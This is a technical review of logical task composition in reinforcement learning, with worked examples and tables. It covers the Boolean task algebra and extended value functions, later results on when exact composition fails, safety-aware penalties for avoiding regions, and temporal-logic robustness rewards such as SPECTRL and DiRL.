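Nangue Tasse shows that tasks with graded rewards still form a De Morgan algebra, the structure behind fuzzy logic. It has every property of a Boolean algebra except the complement laws. De Morgan's laws still hold, so "not (A or B)" equals "not A and not B". But the same expression can mean different things under graded and two-valued rewards. On a grid where the reward for "left" rises gradually towards the left wall, "not left" means "go right", whereas with two-valued rewards it means "anywhere except the left wall". A contradiction such as "left and not left, and bottom and not bottom"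 sends the agent to the centre of the grid with graded rewards, but gives the empty task with two-valued ones.

When rewards take only two values, the set of goals that earn the higher reward completely describes a task. For example, the task "Top" is the set {top left, top right}. OR is the union of two sets, AND is their intersection, and NOT is the set of all remaining goals. Nangue Tasse proves that the tasks and the sets of goals have the same algebra.

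An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Nangue Tasse and colleagues criticized the contribution as less an algebra of tasks than one of goal sets in shortest-path problems. The description is accurate. The tasks can differ in where the agent should finish but not in how it should get there. A designer can't use the algebra to combine "drive safely" with "save fuel", because both concern the whole trip. The algebra also can't express an instruction such as "first a blue object, then a square", though a later extension called Skill Machines can.

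### What an ordinary value function leaves out

So far the algebra only specifies which task the agent should solve. To solve it without further learning, the agent has to compute that task's values from those of the original tasks, and ordinary values don't contain enough information to do this for AND.

Suppose the agent is in the bottom-right room, 2 moves from its centre. The centres of the other rooms are 8 moves away (bottom left), 10 moves away (top right) and 16 moves away (top left). For "top", the agent does best to finish in the top-right room, which gives 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1.0. For "left", it does best to finish in the bottom-left room, which gives 1.2. The goal for the conjunction, "top and left", is the top-left room, which gives 0.4.

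Neither 1.0 nor 1.2 depends on the distance to the top-left room. If that room were 20 moves away instead of 16, both ordinary values would stay the same, but the value of the conjunction would fall to 0. So no formula that takes only the two ordinary values at this position can return the right answer in both cases. The same problem occurs wherever the nearest goal for each task isn't one that they share.

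Averaging the ordinary values doesn't help either. In a demonstration on his website, Nangue Tasse shows that an agent using the average to collect a blue square can get stuck between a beige square and a blue circle.

### Extended value functions

The solution is to store a separate value for each goal. An extended value function $\bar Q(s,g,a)$ takes the goal $g$ as an extra input. It gives the total reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then does as well as it can while pursuing $g$. To make the agent pursue the right goal, Nangue Tasse and colleagues change the reward:

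$$\bar r(s,g,a) = \begin{cases}\bar r_{\min} & \text{if the episode ends at a goal other than } g\\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\bar r_{\min}$ is a large penalty. Without it, the entries for different goals would often be the same. For example, the task "left" has an entry for the top-right room. Going there is worth −1.1, made up of −1.0 for the moves and −0.1 for finishing at an undesired goal. Without the penalty, the agent would go to the bottom-left room instead and earn 1.2, so the entry would contain no information about the top-right room. With the penalty, finishing in the bottom-left room is far worse than −1.1, so the agent learns how to reach a goal that its current task doesn't reward.

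The penalty must satisfy

$$\bar r_{\min} \le \min\{r_{\min},\ (r_{\min} - r_{\max})D\}$$

where $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. $D$ is the diameter of the environment, which is the number of steps that the fastest route takes between the two states that are furthest apart. If $D$ is 25 in Four Rooms, the penalty must be −2.1 × 25 = −52.5 or lower. In practice, a programmer can use the lowest number that the computer can store.

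The proof that this is enough is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy for pursuing $g$ ends at another goal. The fastest route to $g$ has at most $D$ steps, so it collects at least $r_{\min}D$. To beat that despite the penalty, the agent would have to collect at least $r_{\max}D$ on the way to the wrong goal, which is the highest possible reward on each of $D$ steps. In Four Rooms, the agent would have to collect 50 points on the way, but each move loses 0.1.

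The agent therefore heads for $g$ in every task, provided that it can reach $g$ at all. Since the rewards along the way are the same in every task, the best route is the same too. The extended value of a task $M$ then splits into two parts:

$$\bar Q^*_M(s,g,a) = G^*(s,g,a) + r_M(g)$$

$G^*$ is the total reward on the best route to $g$ that starts with action $a$, not counting the final reward. Only $r_M(g)$, the reward for finishing at $g$, depends on the task.

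The agent can recover the ordinary values by maximizing over goals, $Q^*_M(s,a) = \max_g \bar Q^*_M(s,g,a)$, and it acts by choosing the action with the highest value. This is generalized policy improvement with one stored policy for each goal. Here it gives the optimal policy, not just an improvement on the stored ones, because in a deterministic environment the best policy ends at one goal, and the stored policy for that goal already takes the best route to it.

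### Why the solutions combine exactly

With the values split in this way, the homomorphism takes only a few lines to prove. For any state, goal and action, write $G$ for the shared part and $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two tasks' rewards at the goal. Then

$$\max(G + r_A,\ G + r_B) = G + \max(r_A, r_B)$$

$$\min(G + r_A,\ G + r_B) = G + \min(r_A, r_B)$$

$$(G + r_U) + (G + r_\varnothing) - (G + r_A) = G + (r_U + r_\varnothing - r_A)$$

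Each left side combines extended values the agent has already learned. Each right side is the extended value of the combined task, because the last term is the reward the algebra assigns to that task's goals. By repeating these steps, the agent can solve any task expressed with AND, OR and NOT.

Extended values give the correct result for the fork from the first section. The minimum of the two ordinary values was 10, but the minimum of the extended values is 0 for each branch, so the best available value is 0.

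The proof doesn't use the assumption of two-valued rewards. If a goal's reward is 0.95, the combined solution is still optimal for the combined task, even though the complement laws fail. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) also point out in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that the 2020 result covers this broader set of tasks.

The same argument works for the average, since the average of $G + r_A$ and $G + r_B$ is $G$ plus the average of the two rewards. The two operations are equally easy to compute, so the reason to prefer the minimum is that it represents the conjunction of the two tasks.

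Nangue Tasse's thesis also treats a discounted version in which only the goals give rewards, all nonnegative. If the best route to a goal takes $T$ steps, the goal's extended value is $\gamma^T r_M(g)$. The tasks share the factor $\gamma^T$ instead of a sum, and multiplying by a positive number preserves all three operations just as adding a number does. The penalty for a wrong goal can be 0, because finishing there already earns nothing.

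### Combining "top" and "left"

The table shows the extended values for the agent in the bottom-right room, assuming it starts along the best route to each goal. The agent learns the first two rows and computes the others.

| Task | Top left (16 moves) | Top right (10 moves) | Bottom left (8 moves) | Bottom right (2 moves) | Where the agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.3 | Top right |
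| Left | 0.4 | −1.1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | Bottom left |
| Top OR left | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.3 | Bottom left |
| Top AND left | 0.4 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.3 | Top left |
| Exactly one of them | −1.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.3 | Bottom left |
| Neither | −1.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 | 1.8 | Bottom right |

OR takes the larger number in each column, and AND takes the smaller. "Neither" is the negation of OR. For the bottom-right room, the universal task has a value of 1.8 and the empty task −0.3, so the negation is 1.8 − 0.3 − (−0.3) = 1.8. "Exactly one of them" (exclusive or) is (top OR left) AND NOT (top AND left). In the top-left column, OR gives 0.4 and the negated AND gives −1.7, so the result is the smaller number, −1.7.

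The last row is the most surprising because neither the "top" task nor the "left" task rewarded the agent for finishing in the bottom-right room. The agent can still go there without further training because it learned the route to every goal.

However, an optimal agent doesn't always satisfy the formula. In the row for AND, the agent could also stop in the bottom-right room for a reward of −0.3. Walking to the top-left room is better only if it is fewer than 23 moves away. If it were further, stopping in the wrong room would be optimal for the given rewards. An extreme case is the empty task, "top and not top", where the agent walks to the nearest centre and stops because it has to finish somewhere. To ensure that the agent satisfies a formula whenever it can, the designer has to make the difference between the two terminal rewards larger than the total penalty for the longest detour.

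### How many tasks a few base tasks give

Two base tasks divide the goals into four groups: those that satisfy both tasks, only the first, only the second, or neither. A new task can include or exclude each group independently, which gives $2^4 = 16$ possible tasks. With $K$ base tasks there are at most $2^K$ groups, since some may contain no goals, and so at most $2^{2^K}$ tasks. This limit is 256 for three base tasks and 65,536 for four.

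Nangue Tasse and colleagues find a small set of base tasks by giving each goal a different binary label. In Four Rooms, top left is 11, top right is 10, bottom left is 01 and bottom right is 00. Each digit defines a base task whose desired goals are those with a 1 in that position. The first digit gives "top" and the second gives "left". Logical expressions can pick out any single goal by its label, and OR can join single goals into any set.

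Giving each of $n$ goals its own binary label takes $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ digits, where the brackets mean rounding up. Forty goals therefore need 6 base tasks, since 6 digits give 64 labels and 5 give only 32. The 2020 paper is inconsistent about this number. Its text has the formula $\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor + 1$, which also gives 6 for 40 goals, but the caption to its results mentions 7. The formula is also one too high when $n$ is a power of two. For Four Rooms it gives three base tasks, but the paper uses two.

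Negation also uses the values of the universal and empty tasks, so Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof count $2 + \lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ tasks to learn, or 8 for 40 goals. They later prove that most of these tasks are redundant.

### Experiments in Four Rooms

Nangue Tasse and colleagues train their agent with a modified version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimate of an action's value after each step. The agent records every goal it reaches, so it doesn't need a list of goals in advance. After each step, it updates the value of its last action for all the recorded goals, which lets it learn about several goals from one walk through the grid.

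"A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning" compares the number of samples needed to learn extended value functions with the number needed by Van Niekerk and colleagues' method, which uses ordinary value functions and supports only OR. Over 100 runs, extended value functions needed more samples. The total grew in proportion to the number of tasks for both methods, so extended value functions needed a constant multiple of the samples used by the other method. However, they let the agent solve many more tasks. With OR alone, $K$ base tasks give at most $2^K - 1$ combinations, which is 3 for two base tasks and 7 for three.

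The paper also introduces a larger version of Four Rooms, with 40 goals placed along the walls. Combining tasks with OR can only add goals, so an agent that uses only OR has to learn each of the 40 goals as a separate task. An agent that can also use AND and NOT needs only 6 base tasks. Either agent can then pursue any of the roughly one trillion possible sets of goals. The Boolean agent's advantage is smaller if it will face only a few of these tasks, because the extra training each extended value function needs may not be worthwhile.

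Further tests relaxed the assumptions. In one variant, the reward also rose as the agent came closer to a goal. In another, each task ended only at its own goals, so the agent could pass over the other goals. For each variant, Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained the agent on "top" and "left" again, composed all 16 tasks and measured the results over 100,000 episodes. The original setting gave optimal policies, as the theorem predicts. In the other variants, the policies for most tasks were optimal or very close to it.

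They then made the agent sometimes slip and move in one of the other three directions. The composed policies were again optimal or nearly optimal. But Four Rooms is a mild test of randomness, because the agent finishes only when it chooses to stay. A slip can delay it but can't make it finish at the wrong goal, and it can pick a new goal after every slip. Composition can fail when a random transition decides which goal the agent reaches, as in the previous section's example with purple and blue states.

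### Collecting objects from images

The second environment was Van Niekerk and colleagues' video game, in which the agent receives only images of 84 by 84 pixels. Nangue Tasse and colleagues stored extended values in a neural network that takes an image of the current situation and an image of the goal. After training on "blue" and "square", the agent could collect blue or square objects, blue squares, or objects that are blue or square but not both, without further training. The researchers measured its average returns over 1,000 episodes from random starting positions.

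In a harder version, the objects appeared in random places and the agent collected a desired object as soon as it touched one. The learned values for all other objects dropped sharply around a desired object, because touching it ended the episode. Composition still worked for the combinations Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried. They expect that, in general, the neural network's errors will matter far more than violations of the assumptions.

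The game has six kinds of object, and three base tasks ("purple", "blue" and "square") give each kind a different label. No object is both purple and blue, so two of the eight possible labels are unused, and there are $2^6 = 64$ different tasks instead of $2^8 = 256$. Nangue Tasse shows sample runs for all 64 on his website.

The reviewers recommended acceptance but wanted tests in more demanding environments. One also worried about the penalty for wrong goals. If a goal of another task lies in a narrow corridor and the current task doesn't end there, the agent should walk through, but a large penalty could teach it to avoid the corridor altogether. The experiments in Four Rooms don't settle this concern, since the goals are in the centres of rooms and an agent can easily walk around them. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse,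 James and Rosman, 2025), by the same researchers, extends the logical approach to tasks with arbitrary rewards.

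## What the Boolean task algebra depends on, 2022–2026

Later work on the Boolean task algebra showed that the agent has to learn less than Nangue Tasse and colleagues first proposed. It also showed that exact composition depends on the strong condition that the best route to a goal is the same in every task.

### Two value functions are enough

The extended value for a goal $g$ is the reward on the best route to it, which is the same for every task, plus one of two possible rewards for finishing there. The universal task $U$ always gives the higher of these two rewards and the empty task $\varnothing$ always gives the lower. Therefore, for any task $M$,

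$$\bar Q^*_M(s,g,a) = \begin{cases}\bar Q^*_U(s,g,a) & \text{if } M \text{ wants } g\\ \bar Q^*_\varnothing(s,g,a) & \text{if it doesn't}\end{cases}$$

Every task's extended value function is made up of slices, one per goal, and each slice is a copy from one of these two functions. The two possible slices for a goal $g$ have the same values in any state from which the agent can't reach $g$, because it never receives the reward there. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman pointed out this collapse in *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* (2022). In June 2026, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved it formally and worked out the consequences.

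The Four Rooms example from the previous section shows the pattern. The agent is again in the bottom-right room.

| Task | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Empty | −1.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Top | 0.4 (universal) | 1.0 (universal) | −0.9 (empty) | −0.3 (empty) |
| Exactly one of top and left | −1.7 (empty) | 1.0 (universal) | 1.2 (universal) | −0.3 (empty) |

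An agent that has learned the first two rows gains nothing by training on "top". Other pairs of tasks, such as "top" and "not top", also work as long as each goal is wanted in exactly one of them. In principle, one function would be enough. The first two rows differ by 2.1 in every column, which is the difference between the two terminal rewards, so an agent that knows these rewards can compute one row from the other for any goal it can reach.

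### Doing the logic on sets of goals

Since a task is equivalent to its set of desired goals, the agent can apply the logic to sets instead of doing arithmetic on its learned values. To do exactly one of "top" and "left", for example, it takes the union of their sets and removes the intersection, which leaves {top right, bottom left}. It then copies the universal slices for those two goals and the empty slices for the others. This gives the last row of the table.

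Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof propose a method that needs only 2 value functions for any number of goals, while the original Boolean task algebra needs 8 for 40 goals. But each function still has a slice for every goal, so the amount to learn still grows in proportion to the number of goals.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that a few base tasks give a super-exponential number of new ones. An agent with $K$ base tasks reaches the limit of $2^{2^K}$ tasks only if there are $2^K$ goals to tell apart, and it has to learn how to reach each one. With $n$ goals, there are only $2^n$ tasks, one for each subset of the goals.

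Base tasks are still useful as vocabulary, because words like "blue" and "square" let a person describe a set of goals without listing them. But to define a word, the agent only needs a label for each goal, not a separately trained value function. The 2022 paper's algorithm already collects such labels. As *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (Nangue Tasse, 2024) explains, the agent records a 1 for a high reward and a 0 for a low one whenever it reaches a goal in a new task. It then looks for a Boolean expression of the tasks it knows that produces the same string of digits. If it finds one, it can act on the composed values at once. Otherwise it learns the task and adds it to its library. With $n$ goals, the agent has to learn between $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ and $n$ tasks this way before it can express all the others, which is between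 6 and 40 for 40 goals. Because of the collapse, this range counts the words the agent needs, not the value functions.

### Returns, training and composition time

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared the two methods in several environments. The first was a set of grids with 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 rooms and 4, 8 and 16 goals respectively, as the middle room of the 3 × 3 grid had no goal. They trained every value function for the same number of iterations, so the original method used more training in total. With 16 goals, it required six value functions, compared with two for the goal-set method.

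Even so, the goal-set method earned higher returns until both methods reached the optimal policy. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suspect that the minimum and maximum cause problems early in training. An optimal universal slice is never below the corresponding empty slice, but half-trained estimates can violate this order, so taking minima and maxima entry by entry can mix values from both slices. Copying whole slices avoids this mixing. It also took less time than the original composition, and the difference grew with the number of goals.

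In the object-collection game from the previous section, the original method needed fewer iterations per value function to reach the same final return, but it trained four neural networks, while the goal-set method trained two. When Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof counted the iterations of all the networks together, the goal-set method came close to the best return sooner. The original method's extra base tasks did not improve the final policy.

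The last two environments tested *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022), which extends the algebra to tasks with several stages. In an office grid, one task was to visit four rooms in order without breaking any decorations. In Safety Gym, a simulated robot with continuous sensors and controls had to reach buttons and cylinders, in some tasks while avoiding blue regions. Skill Machines already learned only two value functions, so the goal-set method could save time only during composition, and it did. Returns and success rates were similar for all methods, including a version that trained 13 functions in the office and 6 in Safety Gym.

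These results support the theory, but they come from only three runs in the office and two in Safety Gym. All the methods in the office also shared their learned universal and empty functions, so similar scores were likely.

### Why chance breaks exact composition

Van Niekerk and colleagues' example with purple and blue states showed that the maximum of two ordinary values can be wrong when transitions are random. Storing a separate value for each goal doesn't fix this. Suppose an agent has three actions. Action a reaches goal $g_1$ with probability 0.6 and otherwise reaches a worthless goal. Action b does the same for $g_2$. Action c reaches $g_1$ or $g_2$ with probability 0.5 each. A desired goal gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0.

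| Action | Value for $g_1$ | Value for $g_2$ | Larger of the two | True value for "$g_1$ or $g_2$" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| b | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Action c always succeeds, but the agent picks a or b and fails 40% of the time. The algebra's large penalty for finishing at the wrong goal worsens the problem, because c misses any single goal more often. With a penalty of −50, the best score is −19.4 for a or b and −24.5 for c.

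Adding the values instead of taking the larger one would give the right answer in this table, but not one step earlier. In a state from which the agent can only move on to this choice, its best chance of reaching $g_1$ is 0.6, and so is its best chance of reaching $g_2$. The sum is 1.2, but the true value of "$g_1$ or $g_2$" is 1. Removing action c from the environment would leave both stored values at 0.6 but lower the true value to 0.6. So no formula that uses only these two values can be right in both environments.

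The two-slice rule still holds in such cases, although Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe them as a failure of the collapse. It holds because, for a fixed goal, the extended reward depends on the task only through the reward at that goal, whether or not transitions are random. The last step fails, where the agent maximizes over goals to find its best action. This step assumes that the best policy always ends at one particular goal. With random transitions, the best policy may keep several acceptable goals reachable, and then it depends on the whole set of acceptable goals.

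Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that the number of different policies can be exponential. In their example, the agent has one action for each non-empty set of goals. An action whose set has $k$ goals reaches each of them with probability $1/k$ and gives a reward of $-0.5/k^2$. (Their definition omits the minus sign, but the proof treats this reward as negative.) Suppose the task is "$g_1$ or $g_2$" and reaching a desired goal gives a reward of 1.

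- The action for {$g_1$} always succeeds but costs 0.5, so it is worth 0.5.
- The action for {$g_1$, $g_2$} always succeeds and costs only 0.125, so it is worth 0.875.
- The action for {$g_1$, $g_2$, $g_3$} costs only 0.056, but it succeeds two times in three, so it is worth 0.611.

The best action is always the one whose set matches the task exactly. With $n$ goals there are $2^n - 1$ such actions, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 goals, so no small collection of stored policies contains the best action for every task. This worst case is contrived, because the agent needs a number of actions exponential in the number of goals. A robot with four actions needs at most four different choices in any one state, although its policies across many states may still differ. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also mention exceptions among the linearly solvable problems that Todorov introduced.

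### What the approximation guarantees are worth

The 2022 paper extends the algebra to random transitions with a bound on how much a composed policy can lose, which Nangue Tasse restates in his thesis. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the learned values and $\Delta$ the difference between the two terminal rewards. The loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\big((x + y)\Delta + \epsilon\big)$$

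Here $x$ is 0 if the agent has found a Boolean expression that matches the new task and 1 otherwise, and $y$ is 0 if the task has a single desired goal and 1 otherwise. In a deterministic environment, a separate bound limits the error in the composed values to $x\Delta + \epsilon$. With a correct expression, this limit is $\epsilon$, so composition adds no error.

With random transitions, the guarantee is much weaker. For any task with several desired goals, $y$ is 1. If $\Delta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the learned values are perfect, the bound allows a loss of 20. But if only goals give rewards, and those rewards are either 0 or 1, no policy can lose more than 1. In that case, the bound is no help for the tasks that OR creates. Composed policies may still do well on them, but experiments are needed to find out.

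Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested this in the room grids by making the agent slip, so that each move went in one of the other three directions with a probability between 0 and 0.5. They retrained the value functions for each probability and compared both methods with the optimal policy. Both stayed close to the optimum when slips were rare and fell below it when slips were frequent. The original method fell further, especially on tasks whose formula contained many negations. The table shows how much more reward the goal-set method received with 16 goals, where reaching a desired goal gives a reward of 2.

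| Share of negated terms in the formula | Slip probability 0.1 | Slip probability 0.3 | Slip probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.200 |
| 20–40% | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.509 |
| 40–60% | 0.012 | 0.106 | 0.846 |
| 60–80% | 0.038 | 0.226 | 1.343 |
| 80–100% | 0.039 | 0.301 | 2.343 |

The first and last rows are based on only five and seven observations, but the rows between them show the same trend at the higher slip probabilities.

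Negation is prone to error because it combines three learned value functions, whose errors can add up. Suppose a goal is undesirable in a task, and its true value is 1.0 in the universal task and −1.1 in both the empty task and the task itself. The agent's estimates are 1.1, −1.0 and −1.2 respectively, each wrong by 0.1. The negated value should be 1.0, but the formula gives 1.1 + (−1.0) − (−1.2) = 1.3, which is wrong by 0.3. Copying the universal task's estimate for that goal instead gives 1.1, which is wrong by only 0.1.

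This seems to contradict a theorem in Nangue Tasse's thesis that AND, OR and NOT all keep the error within $\epsilon$ when rewards take two values. But the proof for NOT assumes that the task's estimate is identical to the matching estimate from the universal or empty task, so that the errors cancel. This is true if the agent copies slices. If it trains each base task separately, the estimates can differ, and the thesis's other bound for NOT, $3\epsilon$, applies instead.

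In the object-collection game, the two methods earned nearly identical returns at every slip probability. Only one of the game's five test tasks used negation, and only once. The room grids provide little evidence about the counterexample with actions a, b and c, because a slip in them can't make the agent finish at the wrong goal. The experiment mainly shows how the two methods handle errors in learned values.

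### Why terminal goals can't express avoidance

In the Boolean task algebra, "not residential" means that a truck should not finish its trip in a residential area. Most people would take it to mean that the truck should stay out of residential areas. The algebra can't express this because a formula changes only the reward for where the trip ends, and the penalty for the route, $G^*$, is the same in every task.

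*Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2024) uses the example of a truck that collects waste from residential and commercial zones and takes it to plants that process rubbish, recycling or hazardous waste. The truck must stay out of residential zones only when it carries hazardous waste. A designer could penalize entering residential zones in every task, but the truck would then avoid them even when it had to collect waste there. A designer could also add the truck's load to the state, but this becomes unmanageable as the number of conditions grows.

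Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed two meanings for a safe task. Both count the labelled regions that the agent enters on its way. Ideally, the agent takes a "pure" path, which enters no region except the one where it finishes. The two meanings differ when there is no such path:

- **Minimum violation:** the agent enters as few other regions as possible, whichever they are.
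- **Prioritized safety:** the agent stays out of the forbidden regions completely, and then enters as few of the remaining ones as possible.

Penalties that grow by a factor $\eta$ enforce these meanings, and $\eta$ must be at least as large as the longest detour the agent might need.

| Event | Penalty | With $\eta = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Passing through another region | $-0.1\eta$ | −10 |
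| Passing through a forbidden region (prioritized safety only) | $-0.1\eta^2$ | −1,000 |
| Finishing at the pursued goal when it doesn't satisfy the task | $-0.1\eta^2$ | −1,000 |
| Finishing anywhere other than the pursued goal | $-0.1\eta^3$ | −100,000 |

Suppose a truck with hazardous waste can reach the plant in 5 steps through one residential zone or in 10 steps through two commercial zones, and each zone is one step wide. The original algebra gives these routes penalties of 0.5 and 1.0, so the truck takes the residential one. Under minimum violation the penalties are 10.4 and 20.8, and the truck still takes the residential route because it enters fewer zones. Under prioritized safety the penalties are 1,000.4 and 20.8, so the truck takes the commercial route. If there were also a 40-step road that avoids all zones, its penalty would be 4, and the truck would take it under both minimum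 violation and prioritized safety.

### The price of stricter safety

Minimum violation is the weaker notion of safety, but it fits the algebra well. Every task gives the same penalty for passing through a region that isn't the goal, so the penalties along a given route are again the same in every task. Leahy and colleagues prove that AND, OR and NOT then still work in deterministic environments.

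Prioritized safety makes the route depend on the task, so the formula for NOT no longer applies. The agent has to learn a separate value function for each negated task, such as "not residential". The designer also has to use De Morgan's laws to rewrite each Boolean expression so that NOT applies only to single tasks.

Even then, separately learned negations may not combine correctly. Suppose a task forbids regions C and D, and the only acceptable route passes through a third region, E. The value function for "not C" may store a shorter route through D, and the one for "not D" may store a route through C, so neither stores the route through E. The values for leaving a stored route often reflect only a step away and a step back, so the agent can move back and forth forever. Leahy and colleagues call this chattering and produced it in a grid they designed for the purpose. In the same grid, the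 agent with minimum violation reached the goal by going through D, while an agent trained on "neither C nor D" as a single task went through E.

One remedy is to train in advance on every combination of prohibitions that might come up. The other is to store extra routes for different sets of regions that the agent may pass through. The number of such sets can reach $2^n$ for $n$ labelled states, so this is practical only if the designer knows that few of them will matter. Leahy and colleagues report that prioritized safety often works without either remedy, but they can't guarantee that it will.

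Composition also extends to continuous actions, where an agent can't compare the values of all possible actions. For each goal, it compares the actions that its two stored policies suggest. It follows the policy with the higher value for OR and the lower for AND. It has to learn negated tasks separately here too, even under minimum violation.

Leahy and colleagues demonstrated the method in a small grid, an image-based collection game and a physics simulation with continuous actions. In the game, an agent looking for a square that wasn't purple went around the items in its way, while an agent with the original algebra headed straight for its target. The penalties made training harder, so in the game the researchers first taught the agent to reach items and added the penalties afterwards. In the physics simulation, they trained for a further million steps on the layout used in the demonstration.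 For the two environments that used neural networks, they presented example paths from the best policies over four random seeds, which show that the method can work but not how often it does.

### How much of the original claim survives

The original theorem still holds for deterministic environments in which tasks differ only in where the agent should finish. In these environments, the agent can immediately follow the best policy for a formula it has never seen, which is an advantage over weighted sums and averages. But the agent learns a route to each goal, and the formula only selects among these routes. When the best route depends on the rest of the formula, because outcomes are random or some regions are forbidden, exact composition can require exponentially many stored policies or routes.

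Approximate composition can still work when the assumptions fail. In his thesis, Nangue Tasse trained a simulated four-legged robot on two tasks, walking to the top rooms of a building and walking to the left rooms. To make learning easier, he rewarded progress along the way and ended each task only at its own goals, both of which break the algebra's assumptions. The robot could still combine the two skills with OR, AND and XOR without further training. He illustrates this with sample paths. None of the three combinations required the robot to go to the bottom-right room, which neither task had rewarded.

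## Temporal logic as a language for composing rewards, 2017–2026

The Boolean task algebra combines tasks according to where the agent finishes, so it can't express "stay out of residential areas" or "first a blue object, then a square". Temporal logic can, because its formulas describe whole trajectories. Computer scientists first used its best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), to specify and verify how systems behave. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives short formulas for several standard control tasks, such as "always upright" for balancing a pole on a cart and "eventually always upright" for swinging up a pendulum.

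### Formulas and their scores

A formula uses logical and temporal operators to combine predicates, such as "at the goal", that are true or false in a single state. Truth values alone give a learning agent little guidance, because a near miss counts the same as a complete failure. Many methods therefore use a robustness score, which is positive if a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The designer gives each predicate a function of the state that is nonnegative exactly when the predicate holds, and the operators combine the values of these functions into a score for the trajectory.

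| Formula | Meaning | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| NOT $p$ | $p$ doesn't hold | Minus the score of $p$ |
| $p$ AND $q$ | Both hold | The smaller of the two scores |
| $p$ OR $q$ | At least one holds | The larger of the two scores |
| Next $p$ | $p$ holds one step from now | The score of $p$ one step later |
| Eventually $p$ | $p$ holds now or at some later step | The highest score of $p$ from now on |
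| Always $p$ | $p$ holds now and at every later step | The lowest score of $p$ from now on |
| $p$ until $q$ | $q$ holds at some step, and $p$ holds up to that step | The best result over all steps of taking the smaller of $q$'s score at that step and $p$'s lowest score so far |

The order of nested operators changes a formula's meaning. "Eventually always at the depot" means that a truck arrives and stays, whereas "always eventually at the depot" means that it keeps coming back.

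For example, a robot might have to reach a goal and always avoid a wall. It has reached the goal when it is within 1 metre of the goal, and it is avoiding the wall when it is at least 0.5 metres away.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to goal | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Goal score (1 − distance) | −3.0 | −2.0 | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Distance to wall | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
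| Safety score (distance − 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

"Eventually at the goal" scores 0.4, the goal score at step 3. "Always safe" scores 0.2, the safety score at step 2. The AND of the two scores 0.2, so the robot completed the task and would still have done so with every score up to 0.2 lower. "Safe until at the goal" also scores 0.2. If the robot had hit the wall at step 4, with a safety score of −0.5, the AND would have scored −0.5, but the "until" formula would have stayed at 0.2 because the robot had already reached the goal.

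As with the graded rewards in the section on the Boolean task algebra, the complement laws fail for robustness. A contradiction, "$p$ and not $p$", scores $-|p|$ instead of a fixed value for "false". Scores also depend on units. Measuring the goal score in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 100, which can change which objective sets the minimum. The sign stays the same, so the designer can always tell whether the trajectory satisfies the formula, but the margin is only meaningful if the predicates' scales are comparable.

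### Robustness as a reward

In 2017, Li, Vasile and Belta wrote robot tasks in TLTL, a variant of LTL, and derived continuous rewards directly from the formulas.

Robustness is a score for a whole trajectory, while standard algorithms add up a reward for each step. A designer can give the robustness score as a reward at the end of an episode, but then the agent has to learn which actions were good from a single number. Adding up scores at each step gives more frequent feedback but changes the objective. Suppose one trajectory has goal scores of −3, −2.5, −2, −1 and 0.4, and another has −3, −2, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. Only the first reaches the goal, and "eventually" correctly scores it higher, at 0.4 compared with −0.1. But the sums are −8.1 and −5.3, so maximizing the sum favors the trajectory that waits just outside the goal.

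Robustness also stays the same through a lot of partial progress. In the example with the wall, the robot could end up anywhere from 0 to 0.8 metres from the goal at step 3, and its overall score would still be 0.2. Smooth approximations of the minimum reduce this problem.

### SPECTRL and DiRL

A second route uses a language designed for reinforcement learning. In SPECTRL, published in 2019, a designer writes tasks with four constructions: "achieve" a condition, do a task while "ensuring" a condition, do one task after another, or do one task "or" another. The original method turned the written task into a finite state machine that tracks progress and provides continuous rewards. SPECTRL covers less than LTL because every task must be completable in a finite trajectory, so a designer can't ask a robot to patrol forever.

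In *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) use the same language but split the task into smaller learning problems. Their algorithm, DiRL, turns a specification into a graph. Each vertex is a region the agent must reach, and each edge is the subtask of getting from one region to the next. They prove that a trajectory satisfies the specification exactly when it follows some safe path through the graph to a final vertex. The number of vertices grows only in proportion to the length of the specification.

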